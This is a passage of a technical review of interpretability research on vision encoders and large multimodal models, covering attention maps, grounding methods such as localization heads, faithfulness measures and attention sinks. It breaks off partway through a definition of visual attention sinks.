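# Interpreting vision foundation models and large multimodal models

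## What these models are and what there is to explain

A vision foundation model is a large image model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO family are well-known examples. A large multimodal model (LMM), also called a VLM, LVLM or MLLM, takes images and text as input and writes text. Most LMMs contain a vision foundation model. Interpretability researchers try to find out why such a model produced a given output, including whether the image had much influence on it.

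### From pixels to tokens

Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that were first built for text and process a sequence of vectors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that vision encoders still commonly use to turn an image into such a sequence. The model divides an image of H × W pixels into a grid of N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. It flattens each patch's colour values into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. An extra vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence and collects information about the whole image.

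A 336 × 336 pixel image divided into 14-pixel patches gives a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 patches. Any map of the model's attention over that image therefore has only 24 × 24 cells, even if a paper's figure smooths it.

### Attention, heads and the residual stream

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then processes each token separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the two steps like this, with z for the whole sequence of vectors and LN for a normalization that keeps the numbers in a steady range:

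z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

Because of the "+ z" at the end of the first line and its counterpart in the second, each step adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask what a particular layer contributed to it, or read it at an intermediate layer.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the formula for the attention step:

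Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model computes three shorter vectors of length d from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. If a token's scaled scores for three others are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token then receives the weighted sum of the three value vectors.

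An attention head is one such unit, with its own learned matrices for making queries, keys and values. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, and the heads are the only place where tokens exchange information. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a picture of a head, called an attention map, by taking the query of the last text token, keeping only the weights it gives to the image tokens, and laying those weights out on the patch grid. The weights show how much of each value vector the head mixed in, but not what the value vectors contained or whether any later layer used the result.

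### What the encoders learn to do

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and forms all N × N combinations of an image with a text. It raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each step used about 1.07 billion combinations. Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. The user writes the candidate labels as text, and CLIP chooses the label whose vector is nearest to the image's vector.

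SigLIP keeps the two encoders and changes the arithmetic. CLIP's training loss normalizes each pair's score against all the other pairs in the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, instead treat every combination as its own yes-or-no decision. For an image vector x and a text vector y, the loss is

−log σ( z · (t x·y + b) )

where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and t and b are a learned scale and offset. The benefits are mostly practical: the method needs less memory and does better with small batches. For interpretation, CLIP and SigLIP share the useful property that anyone can compare an image's vector directly with the vector of a phrase.

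DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), is trained without text. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network of the same design. Both receive crops of the same image, but the teacher gets only large crops, typically more than half the picture, while the student also gets small ones. The student therefore has to produce from a fragment what the teacher produced from most of the scene. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, so training uses no outside supervision. When Caron and colleagues plotted the class token's attention in the last layer, the maps traced the outlines of objects, though the network had not been trained to find them. This result is a large part of why people became interested in the attention maps of vision models.

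In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 7 billion parameters and showed that one frozen copy of the model could match or outperform specialized systems on object detection, segmentation and other tasks.

### How an LMM joins the parts

A typical LMM has three components: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a projector that maps those vectors into the space the language model works in, and a language backbone that generates the text. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, LLaVA-1.5, which was built from public data. Its encoder is a CLIP model for 336-pixel images, its projector is a two-layer MLP, and its backbone is Vicuna, an open language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix multiplication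 as its projector.

The projected vectors, called image tokens, join the text tokens in one sequence. The language model handles them as extra context tokens, with no change to its architecture (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). An image token has the same length as a word vector, but it need not resemble the vector of any word in the vocabulary. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tools from language-model research carry over to LMMs with moderate adjustments, but it singles out putting visual vectors into human terms as a problem that needs new methods.

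Training happens in two stages. Developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector on image-caption pairs (558,000 for LLaVA-1.5). They then train the projector and the language model together on instructions and answers about images (665,000 examples for LLaVA-1.5).

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 receives only the image, so it produces the same vectors whatever the user asks. In the language backbone, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so if the image comes before the question, the image tokens cannot depend on the question either. The model can then select the relevant part of the picture only when later text tokens draw on the image tokens, which is why so many studies concentrate on attention from text to image.

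The 7-billion-parameter version has 576 image tokens and a language backbone of 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*). Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide (*ViCA*, 2026), which leaves 128 for each head. Every time the model generates a token, its heads assign 1,024 × 576 = 589,824 weights to the image, so a twenty-token answer produces almost 12 million. To show these weights as a map, a researcher first has to choose which ones to look at or how to average them.

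LLaVA-1.5 is old and small by the standards of late 2026. Researchers still use it heavily because its weights are open and its structure is simple, but findings about it may not hold for other models. Even its close successor, LLaVA-NeXT, processes images differently. It encodes an image in up to five separate pieces, which can produce 2,880 image tokens, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports.

### How researchers explained image classifiers

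Before these models, researchers usually tried to explain classifiers, which are networks that score an image for each label on a fixed list. The question was fairly clear, such as which pixels raised the score for "dog", and the answer was usually a heatmap.

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls Grad-CAM a cornerstone of the field. Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute how strongly the score for one label would respond to small changes in each of the network's late feature maps. It weights the maps by these sensitivities, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap for that label. A different label gives a different heatmap from the same image. Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. The researcher covers one part of the image at a time, runs the classifier again and notes how far the score drops.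 Other approaches included networks that first predict human-chosen concepts such as wing colour and then classify from those, but the standard output was one heatmap per label.

### What changed

When an LMM describes a photograph as "a dog chasing a ball in a park", the words "dog", "ball" and "park" depend on different parts of the picture. "Chasing" depends on a relation between the dog and the ball, and "a" presumably depends on grammar. A single heatmap for the sentence blends all of this. A heatmap for each word is possible, but every generated token also depends on the tokens before it, so the evidence for "ball" includes the word "chasing" as well as the pixels of the ball.

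These models also have no fixed list of possible outputs. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, chooses among 1,000 categories, so a researcher can always ask why it preferred one label to another. With CLIP, the user supplies the labels, and an LMM can write anything. "It's a spaniel" and "a small brown dog" may both be correct, and the researcher has to decide whether they count as the same answer before measuring whether an intervention changed it.

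A harder problem is that the answer may come from the language prior, which is what the model would answer from the text alone, rather than from the image. Liu and colleagues note that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, and they attribute this to a lack of such questions in its training data. Adding one dataset of short questions and answers, together with a prompt that specified the answer format, raised its score on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, from 809.6 to 1,323.8 with no change in image resolution. The new data could have taught the model both to use the image better and to answer in a better way, but the gain suggests that much of what looked like a failure to perceive had another cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of methods, also cites experiments in which pretrained models favoured language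 over vision, though these tested systems older than current LMMs.

A search engine, a medical classifier and several LMMs may all use the same CLIP or DINO encoder, so a defect in the encoder can affect all of them, and a good account of its features would help us understand all of them. But we can know that the encoder represents some property without knowing whether a given application uses it.

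These models are also much larger than earlier classifiers. ResNet-50, for years a standard classifier, has about 23 million parameters. The language backbone of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model has around 300 times as many, and many multimodal models are larger still. Finally, many of the most capable models are available only through an API, a service that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Without access to attention weights, activations or gradients, researchers cannot use Grad-CAM, and occlusion is among the few older methods left.

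### Faithfulness, plausibility and overlap

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the output depended on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. It can be either one without the other. Suppose an LMM answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, and the attention map highlights the banana. The map is plausible, but the language prior for bananas is also "yellow". If the model gives the same answer when the banana is painted green or covered up, the map was not faithful. A classifier, on the other hand, might recognize boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the water, and many viewers would think the heatmap was wrong.

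Wan and colleagues use the related terms fidelity and understandability, and they measured both for twelve heatmap methods of the Grad-CAM type on a dataset of bird photographs. For fidelity, they blanked the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and recorded the drop in the classifier's confidence. For understandability, they measured the share of the image above a brightness threshold in the heatmap, assuming that compact maps are easier to read, though compactness is a crude measure of what people understand. A variant called FinerCAM drew the most compact maps, covering about 10% of the image against 23% for plain Grad-CAM, but its confidence drop was slightly smaller (0.166 against 0.177), which means its maps were slightly less faithful by this measure.

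Much of the literature instead scores heatmaps by comparing them with hand-drawn outlines of the object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose the object fills 40 patches of a 24 × 24 grid, and a thresholded attention map marks 30 patches, 20 of them on the object. The union is 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 patches, so the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. A map that marked the whole image would score only 40/576, or about 0.07, because the union would include every patch in the grid.

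Wan and colleagues classify IoU as a measure of fidelity, which seems too generous. A high IoU shows that the map closely matches the object's location, but this is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relied on the object, which is usually what is in dispute. In the banana example, the IoU could be close to 1. IoU suits grounding, the task of linking a word or phrase to the image region it refers to. Kang and colleagues use it this way to check a handful of "localization heads" whose attention concentrates on the object named in a text.

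### What each kind of evidence can establish

Reading attention weights establishes correlation, as does probing. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to recover some property, such as an object's position, from a model's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may never use it. Similarly, Lin and colleagues say that attention gives insight into a model's operation but is not equivalent to an explanation.

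To find out what causes a model's answer, researchers have to change something in the model or its input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* distinguishes two experiments that use a pair of images, such as a cat on a mat and the same image with noise over the cat. If researchers copy an internal activation from the noisy run into the clean run and the model stops answering "cat", that activation was necessary for the answer. If they copy it from the clean run into the noisy run and the model answers "cat" again, it was sufficient, given everything that the noisy run still supplied. Covering part of the image and blocking attention links also test necessity.

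The two properties do not always occur together. When two heads carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, and someone testing only for necessity would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Results also depend on how one intervenes, because a grey rectangle or a zeroed activation can disturb a model simply by being unlike anything in its training.

Only tests with people can show whether they understand an explanation. A list of forty attention heads could pass every causal test above and still leave a radiologist with no idea why the model reported a fracture.

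## Finding objects in attention maps

### Object outlines in DINO

Caron and colleagues measured how closely DINO's attention follows the objects in a photograph. They took the class token's attention map from the last layer, kept the strongest patches until these held 60% of the attention, and compared the resulting mask with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC12, a standard set of annotated photographs. DINO's masks had an IoU of 45.9%, while a network of the same design trained with labels reached 27.3% and the random baseline 22.0%. The example masks in the paper come from each network's best head. Other heads in DINO's last layer attended to different objects or parts of objects.

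An IoU of 46% would be poor for a segmentation system, but DINO was not trained to produce masks. Caron and colleagues suspected that other self-supervised methods would have the same property, and later measurements support this. *Teaching Matters* (2022) reports that MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which also train without labels, all produce attention maps that match objects about as well as DINO's. In *ViTAMINS* (2026), maps from several self-supervised methods also separate foreground from background, though this was judged by eye.

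*Teaching Matters* found that CLIP, the encoder inside many LMMs, and label-trained networks had much poorer late-layer maps than self-supervised networks, though their early and middle layers were more comparable. Averaging the maps of CLIP's patch tokens instead of using the class token's map greatly raised the final layer's IoU. A poor map from one token is therefore weak evidence that the network no longer encodes where the object is.

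### Which patches belong together

An outline around the most prominent object doesn't show that a network can tell one object from the next. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that receives two patch vectors, x and y, and predicts whether the patches lie on the same object:

P(same object) = σ( (W₁x)·(W₂y) + b )

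The matrices W₁ and W₂ project each vector into a smaller space, where the probe compares them with a dot product. An attention head compares a query and a key in the same way.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, which removes about 64% of that baseline's errors. It reached 84.2% on a label-trained network, 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. *Teaching Matters* reports that MAE's attention maps match objects about as well as DINO's, so a model's attention maps can outline objects well even when its binding is weaker.

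Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds. In the middle layers, the probe's score for a pair of patches correlated with the attention between them, but only at about 0.16 to 0.20, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in attention. They also took the component of each patch vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the image. A segmentation system retrained on the altered vectors got worse at separating individual objects, with its mean IoU falling from 35.1% to 28.2%. Shuffling could have damaged other information in the same component, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

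The 90% figure also flatters the probe, because two random patches of one object usually lie close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate for same-object pairs changes with the distance d between the patches, and fitted the curve

P(same object | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on COCO, a large set of annotated everyday photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the distance-dependent part halved roughly every four patches. The average estimate fell from 0.69 for near neighbours to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches. On another dataset, accuracy on same-object pairs dropped from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. Singal found the same decay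 in CLIP. These networks seem to encode something like "nearby and of the same kind", which often matches "the same object" but can fail on a large bus or a row of parked cars.

### Turning an LMM's attention into masks

In an LMM, objects can be connected to text. *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (Cao, Gui and Wang, 2024) introduced attend-and-segment, a method that turns the attention behind each generated word into a mask without changing the LMM.

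1. While the model writes its answer, record every head's attention from each output token to the image tokens.
2. For each output token, average these weights over all layers and heads to get a single map.
3. Average the maps of all r tokens in the answer, and subtract this mean map from each one: A_norm(i) = A(i) − (1/r) Σⱼ A(j).
4. Use a grammar parser to find the noun phrases, and average the maps of the tokens in each phrase's central noun.
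5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, find its highest point, and give that point to SAM (the Segment Anything Model), a separate network that draws the outline of whatever lies at a given point.

Subtracting the mean attention map from each word's map reduces the effect of visual attention sinks, which are image tokens that draw much attention whatever the text is about. Suppose a patch of sky gets a weight of 0.05 for every word, while a patch on the cat gets 0.04 for "cat" and 0.01 on average. The raw map for "cat" peaks in the sky, but after subtraction the sky has 0 and the cat has 0.03. Subtraction could make an object harder to find when an answer discusses it throughout, because the mean map then contains that object too.

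Cao and colleagues tested the method on grounded conversation generation, in which a model describes an image and links its phrases to masks. The main measure, grounding mask recall, depends on how well the masks overlap with the reference masks and how similar the phrases are to the reference text. The table compares their results with those of GLaMM, an LMM trained specifically to produce masks. All the other models use attend-and-segment.

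| Model | Recall, validation (%) | Recall, test (%) | Mask IoU, validation (%) | Caption score, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaMM | 41.8 | 40.8 | 66.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 18.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 | 15.6 |
| Cambrian-1 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 59.8 | 14.6 |
| DiffLMM | 46.6 | 44.2 | 61.2 | 18.4 |

DiffLMM, a model that Cao and colleagues built, had the headline test result of 44.2 against GLaMM's 40.8. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 also beats GLaMM on recall, although GLaMM's masks are the most accurate in the table. Part of LLaVA-1.5's advantage may come from writing better captions, but captions can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA-NeXT has a lower caption score than GLaMM but higher recall.

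In a simpler test on COCO, Cao and colleagues evaluated the attention maps separately from SAM's masks by checking how often a map's peak fell on an object of the right category. For LLaVA-1.5, it did 34.0% of the time, against 10.5% for random points. The attention clearly carries information about location, although about two-thirds of the peaks missed.

DiffLMM adds a second vision encoder taken from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The idea is that a network has to represent where things are to draw them, whereas CLIP only has to match a whole image to a whole caption. DiffLMM adds a little noise to the input image, runs one denoising step and takes features from an intermediate layer. With these features, the attention peak landed on the right category 40.2% of the time, and scores on general question answering stayed close to LLaVA-1.5's. Replacing CLIP with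 DINOv2 gave only 34.6%, despite DINOv2's strong binding signal, so good object information in the encoder evidently doesn't guarantee good text-to-image attention in the backbone. Cao and colleagues attribute DINOv2's weakness as an LMM encoder to its lack of alignment with language.

### Three heads out of a thousand

Kang and colleagues observed, by contrast, that the average attention map of an LMM is too noisy to locate much, so they looked for individual heads that do better. They used 1,000 image-text pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, a dataset of short phrases that each refer to one object in a photograph ("third from right"). They selected the heads without using the dataset's boxes or masks.

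For each head, Kang and colleagues first add up the attention from the last text token to the image tokens, then average this sum over the 1,000 pairs. Most heads put little attention on the image. They sort the heads by this average and set the threshold where the curve bends most sharply, which is 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They discard the heads below the threshold and all heads in the first two layers.

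The second criterion, spatial entropy, measures how scattered a head's attention is. Every patch with above-average attention becomes 1 and the rest become 0. Patches marked 1 that touch, including at the corners, form a region. If region n contains a share Pₙ of all the marked patches, the entropy is

H = −Σ Pₙ ln Pₙ

A map with regions of 40 and 10 patches has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so H = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Five regions of 10 patches each give ln 5 = 1.61, and a single region of any size gives 0. Kang and colleagues state that the measure runs from 0 to 1, but the printed formula already exceeds 1 with three equal regions. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of heads.

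For each of the 1,000 pairs, the method lists the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those remaining. A head's selection frequency is how often it makes this list, and the three heads with the highest frequency become the localization heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top two are heads 24 and 13 of layer 14. To locate an object in a new image, the method slightly smooths the three heads' attention maps, adds them together, keeps the patches with above-average values and draws a box around the largest connected area.

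Neither criterion refers to what the text means, so a head that always attended to one compact spot in the corner, with an entropy of 0, could pass both. Kang and colleagues provide evidence against this by separately comparing the heads' maps with the true object masks. Heads selected more often tended to have a higher IoU, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Choosing the best three heads separately for each image, instead of using the same three throughout, cut accuracy on RefCOCO from 87.2% to 67.4% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

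The next table shows the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two harder variants. RefCOCO+ describes objects by appearance, not position, and RefCOCOg uses longer descriptions. The table includes five of the ten LMMs that Kang and colleagues tested.

| System | Type | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | localization heads | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
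| InternVL-6B | localization heads | 85.2 | 78.0 | 81.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | localization heads | 80.3 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | localization heads | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | localization heads | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| ReCLIP | other training-free | 45.8 | 47.9 | 59.3 |
| GroundVLP | other training-free | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Shikra-7B | LMM fine-tuned for boxes | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
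| Ferret-13B | LMM fine-tuned for boxes | 89.5 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| CogVLM-17B | LMM fine-tuned for boxes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

The larger models score close to Shikra and Ferret, which were fine-tuned to write box coordinates, but CogVLM scores much higher. The smallest model scores lower than GroundVLP on two of the three datasets, so the advantage over other training-free methods depends on the LMM. When SAM was used to draw masks from the boxes, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 70.3% with one attention head to 74.2% with three, then fell to 65.4% with five.

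Cao and colleagues seem to contradict this. They tested 16 individual heads in DiffLMM, and the best had a recall of 34.3%, compared with 46.6% for the average of all heads. But they chose the heads at regular intervals (heads 1, 9, 17 and 25 in each of four layers). Sixteen heads picked at random from 1,024 would include none of any given three about 95% of the time. They also noticed that a few heads in the middle layers were well localized, but saw no way to link heads to objects without annotations. Both results could be true if a few heads contain most of the localization signal. Averaging all heads and subtracting the mean recovers some of that signal, and selecting the right heads probably recovers more.

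Localization heads can also help diagnose errors. When LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to find the third banana from the right, one localization head's attention map covered both the third and the fourth. This suggests the model had narrowed the search without finishing the count. Researchers would need to intervene on the head, as they have tried with gaze heads, to show that its attention influenced the answer.

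### The right place and the wrong answer

A model may answer a question about an image incorrectly because it attended to the wrong region, or because it attended to the right one but could not make out the details. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations using TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. For each question, they had a box around the text containing the answer.

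Their measure, relative attention, compares the attention for the actual question q with the attention for a generic instruction q′, "Write a general description of the image.":

A_rel(x, q) = A(x, q) / A(x, q′)

Here x is the image, and the division is done patch by patch. Attention sinks get high weights under both prompts, so their effect largely cancels. A patch that receives 0.03 for the question and 0.01 for the generic instruction has a relative attention of 3. Zhang and colleagues then sum the relative attention inside the answer's box and divide it by the average sum for all boxes of the same size in the image. A ratio above 1 means the answer's box receives more relative attention than the average box of that size.

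The average ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four models examined, including LLaVA-1.5. It was similarly high for correct and incorrect answers, which suggests that attending to the wrong place was not the main cause of errors. "Know where to look" is still a generous summary, since the average can be above 1 even if the models miss in many individual cases.

The models' lower accuracy on small text supports the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7% of questions correctly when the text filled at least 5% of the image, but only 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5% (under three of the image's 576 patches). Adding an enlarged crop around the correct box raised accuracy on the small text to 70.0%. It also raised small-text accuracy from 65.8% to 75.6% for GPT-4o, a commercial model whose attention outsiders can't read.

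Zhang and colleagues then used the relative attention map to choose where to crop the image. Their method slides windows of several sizes over the map, picks the one that stands out most from its surroundings, enlarges that part of the image and appends its tokens to the original ones. Without any training, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2%. On V*, a benchmark of small details in very large images, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3%, but only to 47.6% without first computing the map in separate high-resolution blocks. On GQA, whose questions mostly concern larger objects, accuracy barely changed (60.5% to 61.0%).

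Human-chosen crops raised LLaVA-1.5's score on TextVQA by about 17 points, weighted by the number of questions in each size group, while attention-guided crops raised it by 7.4, a little under half as much. Crops chosen by SAM, CLIP or an object detector added less than 2 points, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the right region rather than from giving the model a second picture. Cropping helped less with counting and with relations between objects, where the evidence lies in several places and the method can enlarge only one.

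The region a model attends to often contains the information needed to answer correctly. But the attention map is about as well placed when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so it does little to explain either kind of answer.

### How far the ability is emergent

Cao and colleagues describe grounding as emerging "without grounding supervision", and Kang and colleagues call localization heads an innate property of LMMs. Such language is fair for DINO, which was trained without labels, boxes or text and whose measured masks came straight from its attention. It is much harder to defend for LLaVA-1.5, which both papers rely on heavily.

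Liu and colleagues added two region-level datasets, Visual Genome and RefCOCO, to LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and report that this improved the model's ability to localize fine details. *ExpVG* (2025) describes extracting 112,370 visual grounding conversations from the 665,000 instruction examples, or about one in six. Cao and colleagues trained DiffLMM on the same data and list Visual Genome among its sources. Kang and colleagues use RefCOCO to compare LLaVA-1.5 with "fine-tuned" models, so LLaVA-1.5 and the models it is compared with all had RefCOCO examples in their training data. *InternVL* (2023) also lists RefCOCO and the LLaVA-1.5 mixture among its fine-tuning data.

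It is still true, more narrowly, that neither group trained the attention weights to match boxes or masks, and that LLaVA-1.5 has no component for producing masks. Cao and colleagues contrast their work with systems like GLaMM, which have such components and train them on object-level annotations. They regard ordinary instruction data as weak supervision, which doesn't fit well with the box annotations in that data.

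Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that most LMMs probably hold localization knowledge in their weights, possibly because of training with box coordinates, but can't readily express it. When asked directly for a box on RefCOCOg, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 2.9% of the time, compared with 82.3% when the researchers took the location from its localization heads. The direct score is surprisingly low for a model trained on so many grounding conversations, and a mismatch in the prompt or coordinate format might explain part of it.

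The original LLaVA provides better evidence for emergence, because it was trained before RefCOCO and Visual Genome were added to the training data. Its localization heads still reached 80.3% on RefCOCO, about 6 points below LLaVA-1.5-7B. The later model also has a different projector, a higher image resolution and more training data of other kinds, so the grounding conversations may explain only part of the gap. Even the original LLaVA had indirect help from bounding boxes. Liu and colleagues report that a text-only GPT-4 wrote its training conversations from COCO's captions and bounding boxes, so the text could describe where objects were without including coordinates.

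Attend-and-segment's results also depend on SAM, which was trained on dense spatial annotations and draws the whole outline from a single point. When Cao and colleagues gave SAM DiffLMM's attention map as a rough mask instead of the map's peak as a point, recall fell from 46.6% to 36.5%. They explain that attention tends to land on a few spots within an object rather than cover it. But SAM needs a good starting point. On COCO, random points gave an average mask recall of 3.8%, against 22.8% for points from LLaVA-1.5's attention. The box results of Kang and colleagues don't involve SAM, so they are clearer evidence of what the LMM itself contributes.

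A direct test would train the same LMM twice, with and without the grounding conversations, and compare the resulting heads. Neither paper reports such a test. Newer models are hard to use as a substitute, because their developers often deliberately train them on grounding. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) notes that LLaVA-OneVision's training included more than 50,000 RefCOCO samples and 86,000 from Visual Genome, and that Qwen2.5-VL was trained on coordinates for grounding, detection, pointing and counting.

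## Why a raw attention map can mislead

The methods in the previous section rarely used raw attention maps, partly because of visual attention sinks, which are image tokens that draw heavy attention whatever the question is. A sink can be the brightest spot on the map and still contribute very little to the answer. Even without sinks, sharp attention may not mean the answer is correct.

### Spare attention

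Language models also have sinks, usually the first token of the input. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a common explanation is that the softmax function forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the spare weight collects on a token with little content.

Heavy attention to a sink has little effect on a head's output if the sink's value vector is short. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and 0.1 to a patch whose value vector has length 1. The sink adds a vector of length 0.045 to the output and the patch adds one of length 0.1, so the patch contributes more than twice as much with a ninth of the sink's weight. An attention map shows only the weights, not the lengths of the value vectors.

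### High-norm patches and registers

Researchers found something similar in vision encoders before they studied it in LMMs. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that LOST, an algorithm that discovers objects from a network's features without labels, worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps contained isolated bright spots that DINO's did not. Label-trained networks and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, also had these spots, so the clean maps that made DINO famous were the exception.

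The bright spots were patches whose output vectors had roughly ten times the usual norm, or length. In the largest DINOv2 model they made up 2.37% of the tokens. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. Most lay on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what these vectors contained. A linear probe recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens but only 22.8% from the outliers. The outliers held more information about the whole image. A classifier given a single outlier token identified types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for an ordinary token, although on ImageNet the gap was only about three points. They interpret these results to mean that large networks learn to recognize redundant patches,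 discard the local content and reuse the space to store information about the whole image.

They therefore added learned tokens, called registers, to give the networks dedicated space. Registers join the sequence with the patches and are thrown away at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared from all three kinds of network they retrained. LOST's score on the VOC 2007 photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, so a smoother map isn't always more useful. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to mimic registers without retraining, by editing the neurons that create the high-norm tokens. Registers don't remove the underlying behaviour, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that they can become sinks themselves. But a register has no position in the picture, so it doesn't put a bright spot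 on the map.

### Sinks inside the language backbone

The group that identified localization heads also documented sinks in LMMs. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5 attended to the same irrelevant patches whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". These patches had enormous values in a few fixed entries of their residual-stream vectors, known as massive activations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the entries are numbers 1415 and 2533 of 4,096, the same two that are extreme in the language model's own first-token sink. For a vector x with D entries, Kang and colleagues compute

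φ(x) = max |x[d]| / √( (1/D) Σᵢ x[i]² )

where d runs over the sink entries only. They count a token as a sink if φ is at least 20. At that threshold, one entry out of 4,096 accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length.

To test whether the sinks mattered, they blocked the sinks from passing anything to the text tokens. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks also added much less to the residual stream than other image tokens did, despite their high attention weights.

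Kang and colleagues correctly describe the sinks as mostly background patches, but most image tokens are in the background anyway, so that clearly isn't what makes a token a sink. On the Pascal-VOC photographs, 90.5% of sinks and 82.9% of all image tokens were in the background. On COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

### A shared key direction

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for the property that does. They examined ten more recent LMMs on V*, the benchmark of small details in large images, because it includes a box around the object each question is about.

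Their definition starts from the attention that each token receives from the question, averaged over heads and question tokens. For an image token j, the share rⱼ is its part of the total attention on the image. With n image tokens, perfectly even attention would give each a share of 1/n. A token is a visual attention sink if

n · rⱼ ≥ 100

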